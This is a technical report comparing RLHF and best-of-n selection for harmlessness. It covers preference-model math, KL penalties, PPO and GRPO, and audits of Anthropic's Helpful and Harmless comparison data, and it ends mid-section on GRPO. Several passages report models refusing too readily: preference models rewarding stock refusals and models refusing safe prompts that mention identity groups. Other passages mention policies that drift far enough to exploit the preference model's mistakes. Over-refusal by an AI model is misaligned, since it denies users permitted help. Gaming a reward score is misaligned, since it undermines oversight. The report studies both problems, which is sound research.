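# Training language models to be harmless with a preference model: reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n selection

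## A preference model and two ways to use it against harmful answers

A preference model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer written by a language model. It learns to do this from people's choices between pairs of answers. If those people were judging harm, a higher score means that they would probably find the answer less harmful. Developers of chat assistants can use this score in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to write higher-scoring answers by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The second is best-of-n selection, which leaves the weights unchanged. The model writes n answers to each question, and the user sees only the one that scores highest.

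### Answers as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A language model therefore gives a probability to every possible answer, and a user who asks the same question twice may get two different replies.

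Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, and only two answers are possible. One gives working instructions, and the other declines and suggests phoning the neighbour. If the model produces each half the time, its distribution over answers to this prompt is 50% and 50%. A real distribution works the same way but covers an enormous number of texts. Researchers call such a distribution a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The starting model is the policy before anyone has optimised it against a score.

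Making the assistant less harmful means moving probability away from the instructions. Qualities such as harmlessness and tone are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, as Liu and colleagues point out, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Developers can therefore collect comparisons instead of writing an ideal answer to every awkward question for the model to imitate. A preference model learns from those comparisons to score answers nobody has judged.

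### What the score means

To build a preference model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred in each pair gets the higher number. The result is called a reward model in many papers.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952, links the numbers to people's choices. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

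P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic. When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If A scores two points higher, it is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, and each further point adds less. Elo ratings in chess also convert a gap in scores into a probability, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of preference-model score with about 174 Elo points.

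The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. If the training data only compare answers to the same prompt, the amount added could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predictions for those comparisons.

The gap also doesn't measure how much damage an answer would do. It predicts how reliably people choose one answer over another, and people may agree just as strongly that a rude answer is worse than a polite one as that a dangerous answer is worse than a safe one. The basic formula also treats everyone making the comparisons as if they had the same preferences, but Liu and colleagues stress that people differ in expertise, attention and values. An 88% prediction therefore describes how a particular pool of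 judges would choose.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) call the preference model's score a harmlessness score, with lower values for more harmful answers. (Red teaming means having people try to draw harmful answers out of a system, so that its developers can measure and reduce them.) The name is a slight simplification, because their preference model also learned from comparisons of helpfulness. They included these because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, and a score that reflected only harm would have rewarded that.

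### Training on the score and selecting by it

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a practice prompt and the preference model scores the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. After many rounds, developers can deploy the policy without the preference model. In the lock-picking example, training might raise the probability of declining from 50% to 90% and lower the probability of giving instructions from 50% to 10%. The user gets one answer sampled from this new distribution.

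Best-of-n selection leaves the split at 50–50 and draws more than once. With n = 2, the user sees the instructions only if both draws are instructions, which happens 25% of the time. With n = 4 it happens about 6% of the time, and with n = 16 only once in 65,536 questions. These figures assume that the preference model always ranks the two answers correctly. They also depend heavily on the starting model, because selection can only return answers that model produces. If it gave instructions 99% of the time, 16 draws would contain no refusal in about 85% of cases.

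The two methods also use the score differently. Best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring candidate, whether it leads by a hundredth of a point or by five points. In reinforcement learning, the size of the lead matters because a larger reward changes the weights more.

Ganguli and colleagues observe that RLHF takes a lot of compute during training but little afterwards, and that the reverse is true of selection. Their selection systems generated 16 answers for every one or two that people saw. Each system also had to run its preference model alongside the language model, so a system of nominally 52 billion parameters (the individual weights) really had twice that number. Crowdworkers who talked to the selection models for Bai and colleagues reported that these models were slower, and the researchers raised the workers' pay to compensate.

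### Measuring how far the answers have moved

Both methods replace the starting model's distribution over answers with another one, and it helps to have a number for the size of the change. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible answer, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old probability. Then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by its new probability:

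KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / old(y) ),

where the sum runs over all answers y. The unit is the nat. For the policy that training moved from 50–50 to 90–10, the sum has two terms:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero. Best-of-2 selection turns 50–50 into 75–25, a divergence of 0.13 nats. A policy that always declined would have a divergence of 0.69 nats, the maximum when the two answers start out equally likely. Unlike a true distance, the divergence depends on the order of the distributions, so swapping the old and new ones in the 90–10 example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. Work on RLHF normally puts the new policy first and the starting model second.

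In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the measure from the reward to penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. The preference model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a policy that drifts far enough can get high scores for answers that people would not like. The measure also lets us compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection on a common scale. Selection changes no weights, but the selected answers still follow a distribution, and we can measure how far that distribution is from the starting model's, as we can for a trained policy.

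### What "rejection sampling" means

Much of the literature on this comparison uses the term "rejection sampling", which comes from computational statistics but has since changed its meaning. Lambert (2026) explains the original meaning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey. In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. One draws from a simpler distribution and applies a test to each draw to decide whether to keep it.

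*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies rejection sampling in this original sense to language models. For each candidate answer, its algorithm compares a random number with a threshold that depends on how far the candidate scores below the best one. The accepted answers are meant to follow an estimate of the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Best-of-n selection always picks the highest-scoring candidate, without a random test, so it isn't rejection sampling in the statistician's sense.

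The papers of 2021 and 2022 called it rejection sampling anyway. *WebGPT* (2021), on a question-answering model that could browse the web, lists "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" among its methods. It describes drawing 4, 16 or 64 answers and keeping the one that the reward model ranks highest, with no additional training. Bai and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues use the term the same way and shorten it to RS.

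The shift appears in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models. Meta's researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and picked the best, as Bai and colleagues had done, but then went "one step further" and trained the model on those answers. They called the whole procedure rejection sampling fine-tuning, and later work has mostly used the name for the training. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses it as another name for RAFT, an algorithm that fine-tunes a model on its own top-ranked answers. Lambert defines rejection sampling as fine-tuning on the top answers and treats best-of-n as a closely related method that doesn't change the model.

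Even so, older works are sometimes classified under the newer definition. Lambert lists both *WebGPT* and the paper by Bai and colleagues as using rejection sampling, although neither fine-tuned its policy on the selected answers. Conversely, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents best-of-n as both an answering technique and a training method.

To avoid confusion, this report does not use "rejection sampling" on its own. "Best-of-n selection" means choosing among a model's samples without changing the model, and "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" means training the model on the chosen samples. The fine-tuned model has new weights and generates only one sample per reply, so answering takes no more compute than it does for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. However, no selection step filters out a bad sample before the user sees it.

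### The expectation of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues built both kinds of system from the same language model and preference model. They first gave the language model a prompt of example dialogues that steered it towards being helpful, honest and harmless. For the selection system, they sampled 16 answers from this prompted model, ranked them with the preference model, and showed the two least harmful to the crowdworker, who picked the worse one at each turn. For the trained system, they used reinforcement learning to raise the prompted model's score from the same preference model. They expected "RLHF models to behave similarly (but not exactly) to RS models", where RS (rejection sampling) has its older meaning of best-of-n selection.

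They offered this as an intuition, without a derivation. Bai and colleagues, who had described the models in an earlier paper, came closer to an argument. Over much of their reinforcement learning runs, the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They saw a similar pattern in older work on summarisation, which included an analysis of best-of-n selection. They took this to suggest that reinforcement learning might be changing the policy in much the same way as best-of-n selection from the starting model would.

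That is only suggestive, because two policies can reach the same average score at the same KL divergence and still give different answers. For example, one might refuse curtly whenever a question looks risky, while the other explains what is wrong with the request. There is also reason to expect the two methods to behave differently. Selection runs the preference model on every question a user asks, including questions unlike any in training, whereas a trained policy has to generalize from its training prompts. Reinforcement learning can also keep making an answer more probable even if the starting model hardly ever produced it. In the red-team test, the two systems had similar harmlessness scores at the largest model size, but the researchers thought the selected answers tended to be evasive.

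The comparison still matters for current systems, although RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a language model's initial training. Lambert describes it as the dominant part of one stage, preference fine-tuning, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He also reports that the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query, commonly use techniques related to best-of-n selection. In some systems, AI judges now supply comparisons that people used to make. A program that can check a sum or run code usually can't check whether an answer is harmful. Liu and colleagues conclude that checkable rewards complement RLHF rather than replace it, because they don't directly capture safety or tone.

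The 2022 papers left open a practical question. Given the same starting model and the same preference model, how should a trained model's answers differ from selected ones, how have they differed in tests, and when is each method the better choice? This report starts with the human comparisons, because whatever people rewarded or overlooked in them affects the score that both methods use. It then covers reinforcement learning and its best-known side effect, a model that refuses too much. Next, it covers best-of-n selection, the theory of how closely its results should match those of training, and the tests that apply that theory. It then discusses the point at which a rising score stops meaning better answers. A developer needs all of this to choose sensibly between the methods or decide to combine them.

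## Collecting comparisons and training the harmlessness preference model

If a preference model scores a curt refusal above a thoughtful one, reinforcement learning makes curt refusals more common, and best-of-n selection picks them out of the samples. This kind of flaw often starts in the comparisons used to train the preference model. The best-documented comparisons about harm are those Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and researchers elsewhere have since audited the public version.

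### Who writes the prompts and what they choose

Crowdworkers wrote the prompts during live chats with a language model, in one of two modes. In the helpfulness mode, they asked for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document. In the red-teaming mode, they asked for help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or tried to get the model to produce toxic language.

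At every turn, the interface showed crowdworkers two answers, either from the same model or from two different ones. In the helpfulness mode they picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the red-teaming mode they picked the more harmful one. The conversation then continued from the answer they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The researchers deliberately left harm undefined and let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, whether the preference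 was moderate or strong.

The harmlessness score predicts the choices of crowdworkers. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and invited the better writers to continue, guessing that people who write well also judge answers well. This regular group eventually had about 30 people. A larger pool of occasional workers did mostly red-teaming. In an anonymous survey of that pool, 94 of 115 people described themselves as white, and nobody gave an age under 25.

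### From a choice to a training loss

Each training example consists of the conversation so far (x), the answer that should score higher (y⁺) and the answer that should score lower (y⁻). In the red-teaming data, the answer that the crowdworker picked is y⁻, because it was the more harmful one. The usual loss for such a pair, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, write out in the course of analysing it, is

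loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here r is the preference model's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into the Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice.

In the question about the neighbour's lock, a crowdworker marks the working instructions as more harmful than the refusal that suggests phoning the neighbour. Suppose the preference model scores the instructions 1.8 and the refusal 0.8. The refusal's score minus the instructions' score is −1, so the model gives the crowdworker's choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If the refusal led by three points, the loss would be about 0.05.

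The slope of the loss with respect to either score sets the strength of the correction, and its size is 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.73 when the model is wrong about the pair by one point, 0.27 when it is right by one point, and 0.05 when it is right by three. Training therefore makes the largest corrections on the pairs that the preference model gets most wrong. This helps when the model is mistaken, but does harm when the crowdworker clicked the wrong answer.

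Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They started each from an ordinary language model, trained it on comparisons they had assembled from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then trained it on the crowdworkers' choices. They made a single pass over the data at each stage to limit overfitting. The preference model takes the whole conversation as input but scores only the last answer.

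### The comparisons that Anthropic collected

The data came in three batches, which differ in the system that wrote the answers.

| System that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (the base set) | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n selection from the starting model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

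The researchers started with a 52-billion-parameter language model that they had trained to behave as if it had just read a set of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues. For the second batch, they trained a preference model on the base set and used it to select answers. For the third, they trained policies by reinforcement learning, had crowdworkers compare their answers, retrained the preference model with the new comparisons and repeated the cycle.

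The data contain 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The two sets differ more in quality than in size. About 63% of the helpfulness comparisons involve answers from the improved systems, against less than 5% of the harmlessness comparisons. The preference model was therefore trained on very few comparisons between two good answers to a dangerous question, though it had many for ordinary questions.

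### How well the score predicts people's choices

Crowdworkers and researchers often disagreed. On about 320 pairs that both groups judged, they made the same choice about 63% of the time, while random choices would match 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with similar projects. They had not filtered crowdworkers by agreement. They also tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations, but this didn't help much because people who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores.

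Low agreement also limits a preference model's measured accuracy. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and researchers and crowdworkers each pick it 75.5% of the time, independently. They would agree on 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 63% of pairs. Even a preference model that always picked the right answer would then match the crowdworkers only about three quarters of the time. Real judgements aren't so simple, and the researchers suspected that these 320 pairs were a poor sample, but a measured accuracy in the seventies may be closer to the maximum possible than it seems.

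The final preference model, trained on all three batches, scored in that range. It predicted the crowdworkers' choice on 74% of held-out pairs from the base set, 70% from the best-of-n set and 67% from the RLHF set. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to tell apart. But the batches also differ in subject matter. Nearly half of the base set concerns harm and none of the RLHF set does, so the drop isn't a pure measure of answer quality, and the 67% doesn't directly measure how well the model judges harm.

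In a separate analysis, the preference model's accuracy also fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both answers in a pair had to exceed. They give several reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability, the training data contain few excellent answers, and two answers that both score highly tend to have similar scores. This affects both ways of using the score, because best-of-16 selection ultimately chooses among the top few candidates, where the preference model is least reliable, and reinforcement learning moves the whole policy towards answers of that kind. More data of the same kind would help only slowly. By the researchers' fit for helpfulness, ten times as many comparisons would add less than four percentage points of accuracy.

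A preference model is accurate when it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and well calibrated when the gap between two scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer. For pairs one point apart, that should be about 73% of the time. Preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, since people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the gap implied. Poor calibration would matter more for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

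Other evidence suggested that the score reflects more than the habits of these crowdworkers. On a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, answers that other annotators had labelled harmful received significantly lower scores. On a set of test pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference model chose correctly 86% of the time, above the 75% average that another group had reported for people. Its most confident mistakes concerned honesty. In one, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections far higher than an admission of ignorance.

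### What follows from picking the more harmful answer

For a single pair of answers, y⁺, y⁻ and the loss are the same whether the crowdworker picks the more harmful answer or the less harmful one. But the choice affects the rest of the conversation, because the answer the crowdworker picks stays in it.

In the lock-picking case, the crowdworker picks the response that gives instructions and then asks which tools to buy. The model then generates both of its next answers from a conversation in which it appears to have already been helping a burglar. Over a few turns, the data increasingly consist of responses that go along with a harmful plan to different degrees. They seldom show an assistant responding to a user who argues back after it has explained its refusal.

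Bai and colleagues chose this design to let crowdworkers exploit the model's weaknesses as fully as possible, which suited their separate research on red teaming. They came to see it as a problem for training. Beyond the first turn, they write, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like, because the data showed only what to avoid. Such a response would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they informally called "hostage negotiation".

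Without such examples, "I can't answer that" scores near the top of the harmlessness scale. The response is easy to learn and few others score higher, which helps explain why some of their RLHF policies avoided sensitive questions too readily. Best-of-n selection has the same problem. If 16 candidates include a stock refusal and a patient explanation, a preference model trained on few comparisons between the two has little basis for choosing the explanation.

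The researchers advised others to have crowdworkers pick the better answer instead, so that conversations move in a beneficial direction. But in early trials, people who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and entered the wrong choice. A developer who follows the advice needs to give clearer instructions, or could have one person try to provoke harmful behaviour and another judge the answers.

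### Why the preference model needs both kinds of comparison

Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share about harm from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained entirely on one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other.

A result below 50% means the model has learned a rule that favors the wrong answer. The answer that does what the user asked is usually preferred in the helpfulness data and usually rejected in the red-teaming data. A preference model trained on helpfulness alone will tend to rank the lock-picking instructions first, while one trained on harmlessness alone may rank "I can't help with that" above a good soup recipe.

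A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has to take the request into account. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may sort conversations into harmful and ordinary ones, then score the answer by the standard that applies. Larger models handle this better. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness comparisons from one to ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model but by only 1.5% in the largest. A weight of two or three gave better average accuracy than equal weighting, in a dataset where harmlessness comparisons were the minority.

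Mixing therefore solves the most obvious problem, a score that rewards refusing everything, but it makes the result depend on how well the preference model recognises harmful requests. If certain topics or words appear mainly in the red-teaming half, the model could learn to treat them as signs of danger.

### What an audit of the public dataset found

Anthropic released these comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) count more than 200 models trained on it. They audited the dataset by hand-labelling 4,200 answers, a random tenth of the 42,000 that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful.

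Only 11.8% of the preferred answers were acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, by producing nonsense, repeating the question or saying that it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The auditors labelled each conversation once, so the exact shares depend on their judgement, but the pattern fits how the data was collected, since nearly all of these answers came from the starting model in conversations that crowdworkers were steering towards harm.

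How damaging this is depends on how a developer uses the pairs. A preference model can learn something true from a comparison of two harmful answers, because the loss requires only a label for which one should score higher. Training a model to copy the winners is riskier, since nearly nine in ten are either harmful or broken. But even a preference model gets little information from these data about how to rank the best answers, and it learns from many of the winners that confusion is safe.

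The prompts also varied in severity. Some crowdworkers asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would spell with alphabet soup. Because there was no definition of harm or label for severity, all of these pairs count equally. Among words for social groups, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness half, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness half.

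To see what a model might learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models on different versions of the dataset. One of them, GPT-2 large, refused fewer than 1% of unsafe prompts when trained on the helpfulness half alone. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones. Its refusal rate on safe prompts ranged from 20% for those mentioning older people to 92% for those mentioning African Americans. Removing every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms lowered the refusal rate on safe prompts to 23%. The same change helped a second model somewhat and made little difference to the third.

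These experiments are evidence about the data more than about RLHF or best-of-n selection. The auditors used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate preference model, and they first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers. That first step trains the models to imitate the same answers that the audit criticised. The auditors also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which a model can also produce when it is confused. Still, the uneven refusals are what one would expect if a model had learned to treat a group's name as a warning sign.

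### How a later preference model scores harm and refusal

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open preference model from the OpenAssistant project, with 435 million parameters, that was trained on the same dataset. They compared it with an earlier version trained only on other comparisons, such as judgements of summaries. The earlier version agreed with 57% of the human choices in the Helpful and Harmless data, and the later one with 74%. The 74% comes from pairs that the model had trained on, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's held-out figures.

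Training switched the model's preference to the human choice on 26% of the pairs, but away from it on 8%. The earlier and later versions both disagreed with the human choice on another 18%.

To find out what the model rewarded, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, refusal and eloquence. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the score with the others held constant. Before the model was trained on the dataset, harmlessness lowered a text's score by 0.85 points. Afterwards it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, and refusal received more weight.

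So this preference model had learned to reward harmlessness, and it also rewarded refusal itself. Such a bonus would matter for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, since it can make a refusal outscore a safe, helpful answer. However, the regression covers only one small model and depends on another model's labels. The preference model's scores also often moved further from the human choices when the researchers rewrote texts to sound more positive.

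Some of the disagreement probably reflects errors in the data. GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice on 86% of pairs where both versions of the preference model agreed with that choice, but on only 34% of pairs where both versions disagreed with it. This is consistent with the low agreement at Anthropic and with the audit's finding that many preferred answers were poor. It doesn't prove that the people were wrong, because two models trained separately could share a bias.

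### Comparing the best of n with the rest

Bai and colleagues used best-of-n selection to produce better answers for people to compare. Pukdee and colleagues describe another use that has since become common. A developer samples N answers to a prompt, takes the best as y⁺, and chooses y⁻ from the rest, either at random or by picking the worst. A person may judge the answers, but often an existing preference model or another language model does. The two procedures have nearly opposite effects on how much the paired answers differ in quality. Two answers that were each the best of 16 samples are likely to be close in quality, whereas the best answer and a random one from the rest of the same 16 may be far apart.

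Pukdee and colleagues worked out what score a preference model should learn from such data. The cleanest case has y⁻ drawn independently from the language model instead of from the same N candidates. With unlimited data, the learned score is then

r(x, y) = ln( P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt,

where P_base is the probability that the language model writes y, and P_best is the probability that y is the best of N samples. An answer scores highly if it wins much more often than it appears.

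The lock-picking example shows how the score gap depends on N. The model refuses half the time and gives instructions half the time, and the judge always prefers the refusal. With N = 2, the best sample is a refusal 75% of the time and instructions 25% of the time, so the score gap is ln(0.75/0.5) − ln(0.25/0.5) = ln 3, or 1.1 points. With N = 4, the shares are 93.75% and 6.25%, and the gap is ln 15, or 2.7 points. The gap grows only because the developer sampled more answers, since the judge and the harmfulness of each answer are unchanged.

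The order of the answers stays correct at any N, so best-of-n selection using the score would give the same results, at least with unlimited data. In reinforcement learning, the larger gap is a larger reward, so the same KL penalty would restrain the policy less. The formula is only approximate when y⁻ comes from the same N candidates, as it usually does in practice, but for models with bounded scores it becomes more accurate as N grows.

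With limited data, a larger N helps because it creates larger score gaps between the compared answers, which are easier to learn because a small error in the scores is less likely to reverse the order. But with a large N, the same few excellent answers keep winning, and the preference model is seldom trained on comparisons between two middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap.

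Their experiments partly support this. On synthetic data, larger N was better with few comparisons, but with about 131,000, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with an existing preference model as judge, larger N again helped when data were scarce. With more data, smaller N did as well as larger N but no better. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 with N = 2. The larger set needed four times as many labels but only half as many generated answers.

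The safety experiment concerns which answers to sample. By the researchers' theory, the gap between two answers grows faster with N when the language model often produces answers of intermediate quality, because the better answer beats these and the worse one does not. Including many mediocre answers, flawed but not plainly dangerous, should therefore help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. The researchers tested this with N = 4 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human labels for harmlessness. Sampling more low-scoring answers gave the clearest improvement in accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

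This advice suits a preference model meant mainly to catch harmful answers. By the same reasoning, teaching the model to prefer a patient explanation to a stock refusal would take more answers that fall between those two in quality, which the 2022 red-teaming data lacked.

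## Training the policy by reinforcement learning on the preference model's score

During reinforcement learning, the preference model scores the policy's answers without human review. The policy may write hundreds of thousands of answers, so a quirk in the score that rarely matters in a single comparison can have a large effect by the end of a run.

### One training step

A step starts with a prompt, which is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. Bai and colleagues made 137,000 prompts by deleting the answers from their comparison data. They produced another 369,000 by showing a large language model about ten good questions written by people and having it write more. Policies learned about equally fast from either kind, so the researchers combined them for variety.

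The policy writes one answer to the prompt, limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) in the main runs. The preference model gives the whole answer a single score, even if the answer opens with a refusal and then gives the requested instructions anyway.

Training adjusts only the last answer in a conversation. It doesn't include the user's response to that answer, so the policy can't learn that a patient explanation might lead to a better conversation later. The researchers hoped to train on several turns in future, which would require another model to write the user's side. Best-of-n selection has the same limitation, because it picks each reply without any information about how the user will respond.

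The algorithm then reduces the preference model's score by a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The advantage is the difference between the result and the expected reward for the prompt. In the most common algorithm of 2022, the expected reward comes from a value model, a network trained during the run to predict the reward.

In the example of the neighbour's lock, suppose the preference model scores the refusal 1.8 and the instructions 0.8, and the policy produces each half the time. The average score is 1.3, so without the penalty, the refusal has an advantage of +0.5 and the instructions have an advantage of −0.5. The algorithm changes the weights to make the refusal more probable when it is sampled and the instructions less probable when they are sampled. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change.

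Training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. If a single parameter controls the odds of refusing, the average update towards refusal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of a refusal. This is 0.25 when the policy refuses half the time but only about 0.01 when it refuses 1% of the time, so learning starts about 25 times more slowly. However, all prompts share the same weights, so a policy that learns to decline questions about breaking into cars may also start to decline the question about the neighbour's door. Best-of-n selection lacks this benefit because its candidates always come from the unchanged starting model.

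### How PPO limits each update

Bai and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. It keeps one batch of answers from changing the policy too much. Let ρ be the answer's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. Let A be the advantage. PPO adjusts the weights to increase

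min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Bai and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. In the lock-picking example, both answers start at 50%.

| Answer | Advantage | New probability | ρ | ρ × A | Clipped ρ × A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +0.5 | 55% | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
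| Refusal | +0.5 | 65% | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Instructions | −0.5 | 35% | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Instructions | −0.5 | 65% | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 |

Raising the refusal's probability from 50% to 60% increases the objective from 0.50 to 0.60, but raising it further has no effect on the objective. Similarly, lowering the probability of the instructions below 40% brings no further gain. The last row shows why the formula takes the smaller of the two values. If an update has mistakenly made the instructions more probable, the unclipped value applies, so lowering their probability again still increases the objective.

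The ratio is exactly 1 when training on a batch begins, so clipping has an effect only after the algorithm has taken several steps on the same answers. Bai and colleagues found that reusing each answer more often usually made training more stable. They used each answer once in their main comparison of model sizes and four times when training the policies on the newest crowdworker data.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch but not over the whole of training, because each new batch starts from the updated policy, with every ratio back at 1. Three batches that each raised the refusal's probability by a fifth would take it from 50% to about 86%.

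### The KL penalty

The penalty on KL divergence is meant to limit the total change. The full reward is

r_total = r_PM − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where r_PM is the preference model's score and λ sets the price of each nat. The algorithm can't sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the divergence from the answers that the policy writes.

Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats, the penalty is only 0.1 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer an answer with a 0.1-point lead only 52.5% of the time. But 100 nats is a large change. Over an answer of 128 tokens, it means that each token the policy writes is typically about 2.2 times as probable as it was under the starting model.

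The penalty has even less effect in the lock-picking example. A policy that goes from refusing half the time to always refusing diverges by 0.69 nats, for a penalty of 0.0007 points, and raises its average score by 0.5 points. The researchers concluded that the penalty probably had very little influence during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". In theory, each value of λ has its own ideal policy, but with a penalty this weak, the learning rate and the length of the run probably did more to determine the final policies. This doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would stop a policy from exploiting the preference model's mistakes.

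Some developers also add an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many different answers. Bai and colleagues did not use one, but they observed that RLHF tends to concentrate a policy on fewer answers. To keep the answers varied when they collected new comparisons, they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

They also used the preference model's score directly as the reward, and wrote that there was no good reason to do so except that earlier work had. They suspected that penalising bad answers more heavily would improve the worst outputs. This matters for harmlessness because reinforcement learning on the raw score improves the average score. A policy that always scores 1 has the same average as one that scores 2 on nine answers out of ten and −8 on the tenth, but the second may be far more dangerous. Best-of-16 selection would remove nearly all the bad answers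 if they were scattered at random, but none if they all came from a few prompts where every sample is bad. In that case, a heavier penalty in training might work better.

### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

A value model takes memory and has to learn what score to expect for every kind of prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the expectation. *FaithRL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason faithfully, gives the advantage of answer i as

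A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean score of the group and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

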